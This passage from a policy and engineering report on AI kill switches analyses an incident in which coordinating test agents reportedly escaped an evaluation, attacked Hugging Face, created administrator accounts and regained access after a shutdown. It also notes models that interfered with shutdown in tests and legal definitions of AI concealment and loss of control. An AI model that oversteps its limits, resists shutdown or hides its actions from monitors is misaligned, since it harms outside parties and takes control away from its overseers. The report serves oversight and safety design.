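Designers can keep more actions in the middle column by making the agent's tools wait before they act. If an agent takes *r* harmful actions a minute, staff need *D* minutes to notice and stop it, and each action waits *W* minutes, the number that take effect is

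*n* = *r* × (*D* − *W*), or zero if *W* is longer than *D*.

Suppose an agent writes ten bad emails a minute for eight minutes before it is stopped. If the system sends each email immediately, all 80 go out. If it holds each email for five minutes, 30 go out. With a ten-minute hold, staff can delete all 80, but every legitimate email also arrives ten minutes late. Long holds, or a person's approval, therefore make sense for actions that are hard to undo, while the agent can freely edit files whose earlier versions the system keeps.

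TechTarget also recommends rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state and is part of CSIRO's pattern. Rolling back a whole database to its state at nine o'clock erases everything customers and staff have entered since. To reverse only the agent's changes, staff need a log that shows which agent made each change, and they should store it where the agent can't edit it. Reversing those changes may not undo their effects. If an agent cut a price by mistake and customers ordered at that price, the company still has to decide whether to honour those orders after it restores the old price.

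### The Hugging Face incident: dates and delays

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on a shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not check how OpenAI discovered and contained the activity, so those dates come from OpenAI.

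The times below are in UTC. Those for 12 and 13 July come from Redwood Research, which also published the investigation. The others come from OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to an evaluation; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
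| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
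| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, blocks the evaluation and cuts network access |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work with the main model's family |
| 29 July | They find and shut down one more version |

OpenAI began to stop the runs about 205 hours after the agents first accessed Hugging Face's data. Less than 3% of that time, 5 hours 34 minutes, passed between the alert on 19 July and the first stops. An instant switch would have removed this delay, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert.

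The delay still did some harm. While it lasted, agents gained more access to OpenAI's own systems, and at 16:48 one created an administrator account. A faster switch would probably have prevented that.

Stopping the agents on the first day of the attack would also have helped Hugging Face, if anyone had known to do it. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on 11 July and downloaded its private source code on 13 July. Stopping them at noon on 11 July would have prevented both.

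Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and the company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the evaluation off until staff understood what the agents had been doing. Stopping only the run that caused the alert on 27 June would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. Staff did act firmly on 5 July, but the evaluations resumed two days later, and that restart did more damage than any slowness in stopping. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

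When only some agents in a group stop, the rest can continue, as happened on 12 July. The agents that stopped that night included the most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Redwood Research thinks an outside process probably killed these agents, though the investigators could not establish the cause. The remaining agents still had access, and the download of Hugging Face's source code came almost a day later.

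OpenAI's response covered most of the shutdown sequence. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also blocked outbound network access and began rebuilding the affected systems. Finding every copy took longest, and the last one turned up ten days after the first stops. On 19 July, agents based on a different model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Cleanup therefore has to include anything a later agent could find and use.

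Only Hugging Face could repair its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. To work out what the attackers had done, it used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it estimates took hours instead of the usual days. Replacing the credentials cut off access, but the attacking agents had already copied source code, and that could not be undone.

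OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that examines models' written reasoning and tool use for signs of misconduct. The company claims that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this claim deserves some caution because OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight. If the claim is right, even a response that took five and a half hours would have been fast enough.

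OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert. Stopping by default seems sensible for an evaluation, because a needless stop mostly wastes computing time. The on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have needed a much stronger reason under this rule.

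### Commercial kill switches for agents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and security companies have since launched products with similar names. CrowdStrike's product is part of Falcon Guardian, a platform that monitors the agents inside an organisation. CrowdStrike says it covers steps 2, 4 and 5 of the sequence, but does not claim that it handles queued work or repair.

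Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* describes a product that works mainly through credentials. JetStream claims that the product can stop a single agent by revoking its access rights, without affecting other agents, and that staff can reverse the action. The product also records who stopped the agent and when. Nvidia launched a third product, Sentry, on 28 September 2026. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their permitted boundaries.

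These descriptions come from the vendors, and neither Cybernews nor Help Net Security reports a test of the products. A useful independent test would start an agent with helpers, a full queue and a supervisor that restarts it. The testers would then press the switch, measure the time until the last action anywhere, and count the surviving copies and the healthy agents stopped by mistake. They should also repeat the test without telling the operator which agent is misbehaving.

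That last condition addresses Ariel Parnes's objection that staff first have to work out which agent to stop, which the Hugging Face incident supports. He told Cybernews that staff must also be able to prove afterwards what the agent did. CrowdStrike and JetStream both combine their switches with monitoring or records of each agent's actions. These features may help, but they need testing at least as much as the switches do.

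Trading firms deal with part of this problem in advance by attaching an algorithm's identity to every order. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert similarly recommends that a company list all its agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity, so that staff can limit or revoke its access. If 50 agents share one password, the password doesn't show which one sent a request, and revoking it stops all 50. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular adds that an agent's identity should be separate from that of the person who launched it. He also suggests sending the agent's requests through a gateway that checks for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in requests, unusually large downloads or repeated permission denials.

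JetStream's method depends on each agent acting through its own identity and access rights. An agent that has obtained someone else's password could therefore keep using it even after the switch has worked as JetStream claims. The password's owner would have to revoke it.

A company also can't switch off agents that belong to somebody else. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security considers a universal kill switch nearly impossible today and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He advises companies to control their own agents and to use ordinary cyber defences, such as attack detection, against everyone else's. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face couldn't switch them off and didn't know whose they were, so it ended the attack by locking them out.

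## Reliability and security of the switch

A company may need its kill switch only once in several years, and a fault in the switch can go unnoticed all that time. A broken wire behind an emergency button, for example, changes nothing until somebody presses the button. The contacts of an ordinary relay, a switch operated by an electric current, can weld together after many cycles, so that the relay can no longer stop the machine. An expired certificate or a renamed server can similarly disable a software kill switch.

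### How often to test

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, distinguish dangerous faults that a system detects by itself from those that stay hidden until the next test or the next emergency. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous faults per hour and *T* the number of hours between tests. At *t* hours after a test, the chance that the switch has failed is about λ*t*. It rises steadily from zero to λ*T*, so the average probability that the switch fails when somebody needs it is

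*P* ≈ λ*T*/2.

Suppose the switch's fault rate λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one fault in 114 years. With yearly tests, *T* is 8,760 hours and the probability of failure *P* is about 0.0044, or one failure in roughly 230 emergencies. Monthly tests reduce *P* to about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that each repair leaves the switch as good as new.

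Someone who tests a single switch may never see it fail. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a part with twice this fault rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one, so a manager could easily conclude that the tests are a waste of time. Among 25 such parts, one should fail a test about every two years. An operator with many identical switches can therefore learn much more by pooling the results.

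The probabilities of failure also add up along the path from the button to the power cut. If the button, the program that relays its signal and the relay that cuts the power each have a 0.0044 probability of failing when needed, the whole switch fails in about 1.3% of emergencies. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, also insist on counting the total signal path. They use the results to compare designs, not as true values, and warn that careless assumptions can produce unrealistically good figures. That caution matters even more for a switch that stops software agents, because nobody has decades of failure records for one.

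### Two switches that fail together

A second switch makes it much less likely that no switch works, provided the two fail independently. The chance that both have failed *t* hours after a test is then about (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3 between tests. With yearly tests and the same λ, that average is about 0.000026, or 170 times lower than for one switch.

Real switches share causes of failure. Suppose that a share β of each switch's faults disables both. The average becomes

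*P* ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

The reliability consultancy exida uses the same two terms, one for independent faults and one for shared faults. With β = 10%, the independent-fault term is 0.000021 and the shared-fault term is 0.00044, for a total of about 0.00046. The second switch now gives roughly a tenfold improvement, and 95% of the remaining risk comes from shared faults. A single switch tested monthly does slightly better, at 0.00037, so an operator should consider testing the first switch more often before buying another.

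Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe two ways parts fail together. A single shock, such as a flood or power cut, can disable them all at once. Shared stress such as heat, humidity or vibration can also wear them out over the same period. Two software switches can fail together if they use the same login service or receive the same faulty update.

Repairs can also disable both switches at once. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, technicians disconnect both switches for a month whenever one needs repair. This adds about 0.0015 to the failure probability, more than 50 times the 0.000026 for two independent switches. Stopping the AI component during the repair removes this risk.

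The worst dependency for a kill switch is the component it stops. If driving software has to process its own stop command, a frozen processor both causes the emergency and disables the switch. The formulas don't apply to this case because they hold only when the switch's faults are unrelated to the emergencies. Some AI models also interfered with shutdown in controlled tests described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. The switch therefore needs its own power supply and processor, and credentials that the component can't read or change. Operators may also have to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, according to August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported in Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*.

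### Deepwater Horizon: hidden faults in both controls

The blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people. A blowout preventer on the sea floor had a pair of blades that should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well. Two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could each close the blades automatically after the rig lost contact with the preventer.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) explains that both pods had hidden faults. Faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a battery, so the pod could not work. In the yellow pod, a valve had two coils meant to work together, but incorrect wiring made them oppose each other. With power to both, the valve would have stayed shut. One of that pod's batteries was probably flat as well, which left a single coil working unopposed, and the valve opened. The blades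 closed, but the pipe had buckled out of position, so they punctured it without sealing the well. Oil and gas flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

The two pods had different wiring faults, but both went undetected because neither the rig's owner nor BP regularly tested the emergency systems for hidden faults. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014), the crew did regularly test the parts it needed for everyday drilling. At the time, neither US rules nor recommended industry practice required tests of the automatic function.

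Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills* reports that an investigator criticized the companies for testing the device as a whole without testing its safety systems individually. A test of the whole device can succeed even if one of two redundant controls has failed, because the other still operates the device. Each control therefore needs to be tested with the other disconnected. The board asked the industry's standards body to require critical tests of the redundant controls.

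Even a test of one control can give a false pass. After the accident, investigators ran the yellow pod's emergency sequence three times, and the blades closed each time despite the miswired valve. In the first test they closed late, apparently because the valve opened only after one battery had died. A tester who recorded only a pass would have missed this sign of the fault. The equipment for testing the valve on its own was also misleading, because it powered both coils when investigators selected one, and only one when they selected both.

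### Cloudflare: a fault that repeated use did not find

Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 began when staff used a kill switch on an "execute" rule, the company's term for a rule that runs other rules. They had used the switch several times before, and Cloudflare says they followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on an execute rule, so an error in the code that handles the rule's results had gone unnoticed for many years.

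Testing the switch more often would not have helped if every test had left out execute rules. This type of fault is present from the start and does not develop at a rate λ. The fault did not affect other rules, but it was almost certain to cause a failure with execute rules under the same conditions. Tests of a software switch therefore have to cover each kind of thing it can turn off and each program that uses that thing's output.

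The failure affected only websites that used a particular set of rules and still ran on Cloudflare's older traffic software. The newer version, written in a programming language with stricter checks, handled the same command without the error. Running two versions limited the damage, much as two switches of different design share fewer faults than two identical ones.

Cloudflare had begun the day's work to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but engineers didn't reverse it for another 21 minutes. If something else breaks just after an operator uses a kill switch, the operator should suspect the switch first and needs a tested way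 to undo the command.

### Stopping trains without permission

The Indian Express (2026) lists exploitation by hackers among the common objections to building an AI kill switch. This worry is realistic, since unauthorised people have repeatedly sent Radio-Stop, an analogue radio signal that orders trains in Poland to make an emergency stop.

At about 23:30 on 25 August 2023, such a signal stopped more than 20 trains near Szczecin, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* reports that freight and passenger trains stopped. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* reports that 25 trains had been stopped in four provinces by one o'clock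 on a single Tuesday. In April 2025, Poland's internal security agency (ABW) announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man in Wrocław, whom it accuses of using the signal for more than a year to stop trains on the city's bridges (ABW, 2025).

The danger of these stops is disputed. Ireneusz Merchel, head of the company that manages the tracks, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the signal creates no danger. He said the dispatcher and the driver immediately check whether it was genuine, and if not, the train moves on within minutes. ABW says the man in Wrocław created a risk of a large-scale disaster. Merchel's account may hold for one false alarm on open track, but the trains near Szczecin stood for two and a half hours.

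Replacing the signal is slow because every train must be able to receive the new one. The Polish Ministry of Infrastructure says that in 2024 the track company began replacing 500 old radio sets and adapting them to a version of the signal that is harder to imitate. The railway can retire the analogue system only once a digital one is running. Until then, it must either accept a signal that strangers can copy or leave some trains unable to receive an emergency stop. Designers of AI systems can avoid that choice by building authentication into the first version.

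### Authentication and speed

A device can check the cryptographic signature on a stop command, usually within milliseconds, to confirm that the sender holds the right key. The command should also contain a time or a counter, so that the device can reject a genuine command that an attacker has recorded and replayed. But a lost or expired key disables the switch without anyone noticing, so the keys need regular tests like any other part.

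People are much slower. Suppose a faulty agent does $1,000 of damage a minute and logging in to the stop page takes two minutes. The login then costs $2,000 each time someone stops the agent for good reason. If a malicious stop would cost $50,000, the login must prevent at least one for every 25 genuine stops to pay for itself. Staff can avoid most of the delay by keeping a device logged in during their shift.

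The Polish railway's method of stopping first and verifying afterwards suits a function that can pause with little harm, such as a customer service agent. It would be a poor rule for an aircraft's flight controls, where a false stop command could itself cause an accident.

### Preventing a stop

In 2017, attackers tried to disable the safety shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute of the Russian government. The attackers entered through the office and control networks, reached the safety controllers and changed the program in the controllers' memory, which gave them complete remote control of the shutdown system.

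Mistakes in the malware exposed the attack. Several controllers detected an anomaly and automatically put the plant into a safe state, and an investigation then uncovered the malware. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says the shutdown began when a check of the controller's code failed. More careful attackers might have passed that check and left the plant running without protection.

The controllers were right to stop the plant when their program could no longer be trusted. But an attacker who only wants to halt production can trigger the same shutdown by corrupting the program. Designers have to decide whether a false stop is worse than running without protection. For a chemical plant with a practised shutdown, running without protection is worse. For a car in a motorway tunnel, an attacker's false stop could be just as dangerous as a blocked one. A radio switch has the same problem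 with jamming. An attacker can jam the signal to block the stop command if the device ignores signal loss, or to trigger a stop if a lease makes the device shut down when the signal disappears.

The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets and audit the physical keys that allow reprogramming. Operators should see an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position. Where other systems need data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which sends measurements out but blocks incoming commands. An AI component could similarly report to its monitor over a link that cannot be used to change the monitor's settings.

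### Local and remote controls

A switch that someone operates remotely cannot be completely isolated. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that a remote switch for AI on a customer's own device needs access to that device, and works only if the user hasn't tampered with it. An attacker might be able to use the same access.

An emergency can also cut off remote control. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon cut the power to the blowout preventer 1,500 metres below, leaving it dependent on the batteries and controls already on the sea floor. Two days later, a remotely operated underwater vehicle triggered another emergency function at the device itself. The unmanned aircraft at Goodwood had no such fallback when its radio kill switch failed, because nobody can reach a button on an aircraft in flight.

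A local button works without a network, and an attacker has to be there to press it or break it. But the people nearby may be unconscious or too close to the danger, and one person can't get to a thousand robotaxis. Most systems that can hurt people should therefore have both a local button and a remote switch, with either one able to stop the component. A remote command should never be able to cancel a local stop, because the person who pressed the button may see something the remote operator can't.

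### When the supplier holds the switch

The supplier of a hosted model can cut off every customer at once. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic did so with its Claude Mythos and Fable models after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. According to Mondaq, Anthropic could not separate US users from others, so it disabled the models for everyone, and customers in the UK lost them without warning. A switch that could select users by nationality would have left US customers unaffected, but Anthropic would have had to build and test that feature before the order arrived.

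In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business processes overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same frontier models. Both companies sell security products, but Cloudflare's customers had already experienced something similar when a supplier's switch took their websites offline.

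The supplier can't know each customer's fallback. For one customer, losing the model means writing emails by hand for a day, while for another it could mean nobody sorts urgent messages from patients. A customer knows its own fallback but can't see an attack spreading through other companies' accounts. So it makes sense for each customer to control its own agents and for the supplier to keep a switch for the whole model, giving advance notice whenever the danger allows.

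Customers can arrange a second model as a backup, but the earlier calculation about shared faults also applies. Two suppliers in the same country may receive the same order, and two models in the same data centre lose power together. A simpler program or a trained member of staff can do less than a second model but shares fewer weaknesses with the first.

### Guards against accidental use

A raised collar around a button stops an elbow from pressing it, and a hinged cover delays a deliberate press only briefly. On a screen, the stop control should be well away from everyday buttons and should name what it will stop, because it is easy to choose the wrong agent. Requiring a one-second press does little harm when the agent writes reports, but a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m in that time.

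False signals can also come from the switch itself. Adding a second switch makes them more frequent if either switch can stop the component, as GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* points out. If each switch produces a false stop every ten years, the two together produce one every five. Designers can require two signals to agree before the component stops, but this makes the shutdown less reliable. The table uses a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests.

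| What stops the component | Failure probability, no shared faults | With 10% shared faults | Does one false signal stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | Yes |
| Either of two switches | 0.000026 | 0.00046 | Yes |
| Any two of three | 0.000077 | 0.00050 | No |
| Both of two | 0.0088 | 0.0083 | No |

The last row also describes a rule that two managers must both approve a stop. This rule doubles the chance that a stop fails, because a problem with either signal is enough to block it. Requiring two signals out of three is nearly as reliable as accepting either of two once the switches share some faults, and one false signal doesn't cause a stop. That makes it a good choice when both a missed stop and a needless one could kill people, though it needs three sensors or buttons where one might have been enough.

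### Drills from the first alarm to the last effect

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" before an organisation gives agents access to its systems. Testers order the agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost access and are no longer doing anything. They run the drill while the agents are working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together.

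A full drill should begin with a harmless imitation of the fault. Testers record when the fault starts, when someone notices it, when that person uses the switch, and when the last effect occurs anywhere. They have to measure the last effect at the receiving end, such as the mail server or the bank. Gulf News warns that people may see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

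The slowest drill matters more than the average. If nine drills take 4 seconds and one takes 60, the average is under 10 seconds, but the 60-second drill may have exposed an overloaded server or a person who couldn't find the page. Some drills should take place at night, under heavy load, or with the normal network switched off. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that its emergency access used to be limited to a handful of people with few tools. A drill without the usual staff would reveal this weakness.

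Drills alone can't prove that a switch is highly reliable. After twelve successful monthly drills in a row, the probability of failure could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the figure of 0.0044 would take about 680 successful drills in a row. Operators therefore need occasional full drills, which find serious faults in the whole path, and frequent automatic tests of its parts.

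Testing can also leave the component unprotected. Suppose that each test puts the switch out of action for *m* hours while the component keeps running. The average failure probability is then

*P* ≈ λ*T*/2 + *m*/*T*,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*m*/λ). With one-hour tests and λ = 10⁻⁶, the best interval is about 1,400 hours, or two months, and *P* is 0.0014. Testing more often than that makes matters worse. If the operator stops the component during each test, the second term disappears and frequent tests are worthwhile again.

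The people who built a switch tend to test the cases they thought of, so outsiders should design some of the drills. California's governor has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for frontier AI models and on independent checks of whether the shutoffs work.

### Why a reset must not restart the component

ISO requires that resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine. The reset only allows a restart, which needs a separate command. Otherwise, a worker who releases the button could set a blade moving while a colleague is still clearing the jam. Similarly, an AI agent that restarts on reset could resume a harmful task while staff are still repairing the damage it has already caused.

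A restart can also happen when nobody touches the control. If the power fails while a saw's switch is at "on", the saw starts again when the power returns. Controllers for large motors often prevent this with a device that stays off until somebody resets it. Software needs the same protection, because a server that reboots usually relaunches the programs it was running. The system should store the stop command where it survives a reboot, and keep the component off until an authorised person turns it back on.

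If several triggers have activated the switch, clearing one must not clear the others. For example, if a monitor and an operator both stop a robot and the operator then resets the button, the robot has to stay off until the monitor's alarm is also cleared.

A reset is a good time to check for hidden faults. A safety relay has two sets of contacts in series, so one can still break the circuit if the other has welded shut. A feedback circuit blocks the restart unless both sets have opened, so every stop also tests the contacts. A software switch can do something similar by sending a harmless test command to the closed gate before it allows a reset. If the command gets through, the component stays off and staff repair the gate.

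## Who must fit a switch and who may order its use

Aviation rules require an autopilot disconnect button, and EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel their orders immediately. Many other AI components have no such rule yet. Lawmakers who write one must decide who has to build the switch, who may use it or order its use, and who is responsible for the consequences. These can be different people. For example, a software company may have to build a stop button that hospital staff press, and a patient may be harmed if the staff press it needlessly or too late.

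### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. The person overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 4(d)). They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (paragraph 4(e)).

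A recruiter who rejects one ranking under 4(d) leaves the software running, whereas 4(e) describes a kill switch that lets the system halt in a safe state. A button that only ended the program would fall short if the system were dangerous without it, so whoever designs the button must also design a fallback. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, calls this a different engineering problem from stopping execution.

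The provider, the company that supplies the system, must make the switch possible. It can leave some measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, but the guide points out that the provider must still work out what the deployer needs to do and explain it. The person who uses the switch usually works for the deployer. The guide warns that in practice staff won't override the system if they have to go through a second team to do it.

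Article 14 sets no maximum stopping time and no limit on the disturbance a stop may cause, so it is much less exact than the aviation rule on autopilots. It also does not give a government the power to press the stop button. Regulators' powers to act against a dangerous system come from other parts of the Act. Aircraft and cars mostly fall outside Article 14, because Article 2 leaves them to aviation and vehicle law.

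An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed providers' duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that covers both building a switch and ordering its use. The details here come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a version Lieu published that is dated ten days before he introduced the bill.

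The bill applies to an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, but only if the company operates the system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

If officials apply the revenue test to each model separately, the bill would not cover a model released in January 2027 until January 2028, however powerful it was, because it earned nothing in 2026. By then the company might have replaced it. Officials could avoid this delay by treating successive models as one system. They could also change the definition, because the bill requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to update its definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days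 and then every year.

DHS would have to require covered companies to maintain four abilities:

- to stop the model from processing requests;
- to end users' access to it;
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- to shut the system down.

The bill also describes graduated measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists throttling among the required abilities, but the bill only requires DHS to consider mandating it. The difference matters because a company that can't slow its model or disable one capability may have to respond to a moderate problem by cutting off everyone.

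DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and DHS would get neither direct access to the company's servers nor a universal switch. Several deadlines would then apply.

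| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the model and its records, notifies users where possible, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
| 48 hours after the order | Last chance to ask DHS to reconsider; the order stays in force |
| 5 days after that request | DHS must decide; if it doesn't, the request fails |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance to ask a federal appeals court for review |

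A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. If a company earns $500 million a year from a model, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily income from the model. If the model earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, the fine would be a little over a third of that daily income. A very successful company might therefore find it cheaper to disobey for a few days, although the Attorney General could also take it to court.

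The bill would fine a company for failing to build the switch, report an incident or obey an order. It does not settle who pays for damage caused by the AI, or for the damage a shutdown causes customers. It does not compensate those customers or protect a company that obeys a shutdown order from their lawsuits. Those disputes would depend on contracts and other laws.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

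Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by two incidents, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The text doesn't clearly reach either of them. It recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
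- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

All four count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and reportedly involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

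On the first point, DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment when they ran commands on another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that its evaluation was still in progress and that "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined, doesn't require a controlled environment. Nobody should have to settle that question during an attack, so a better exclusion would cover only effects that stay inside the test environment. Congress would have to make that change, because DHS's power to update definitions doesn't extend to covered incidents.

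An unreleased model is harder to cover, since it has no outside users and no revenue. DHS might treat it as a new version of a system already on sale, or use its rulemaking power to widen the definition. Otherwise the bill would not cover the most capable model in a laboratory until the company released it, even if the model's agents could already reach the internet.

Even with wider definitions, the reporting deadline would have been too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after it becomes aware of one. If the compromised service that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July had counted as an incident, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after OpenAI had found and shut down the last version.

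The duty to maintain a working shutdown ability might have helped more. OpenAI needed ten days to find every version of the model, and a company that had prepared for a complete shutdown could probably have done it faster. But the bill doesn't explicitly require regular drills. It requires DHS to check compliance after the company confirms it has carried out an emergency order, which is a bad time to find a hidden fault in the switch. DHS would also publish standards for shutting down AI systems, but these would be voluntary.

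### The order that cut off everyone

The Anthropic case had a different cause. Lieu's office says Mythos and Fable were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department resorted to export law, an awkward tool for the purpose, to turn them off. But the June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic turned the models off for everybody because it reportedly couldn't separate those users from the rest.

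Suppose a model has 10 million users and an order targets the 3 million who are foreign nationals. A selective switch would cut off only those 3 million. A switch that can only turn the model off would cut off all 10 million, so 70% of the people who lost access would not be targets of the order. If the company had already verified the citizenship of 90% of the other 7 million, it could have kept serving 6.3 million of them and cut off only 700,000 needlessly.

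Selecting users by nationality is especially difficult. A network address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, since a French citizen may live in Ohio. To obey such an order exactly, a company would need passports or similar documents from millions of people, nearly all of whom will never misuse the model. They would give up a lot of privacy for a switch the company may never need. Selecting by account or by capability is more practical. If hacking was the concern, a reliable block on hacking requests from all users might have left the models available for other work.

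The AI Kill Switch Act would help with this by requiring companies to be able to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use, but it probably wouldn't have authorised an order like the one in June. A dangerous ability is not a covered incident until the system causes enough harm, evades control or does something else on the bill's list. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a system "poses a credible risk". In the text, a credible risk is relevant to the graduated measures DHS must consider when it writes its rules, but an emergency order requires an incident that has already occurred.

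An official considering a narrow order should therefore first ask what the company's switch can shut off separately. If it can only shut off the whole service, the official has to weigh the danger against the loss of that service.

### Rival bills and California's order

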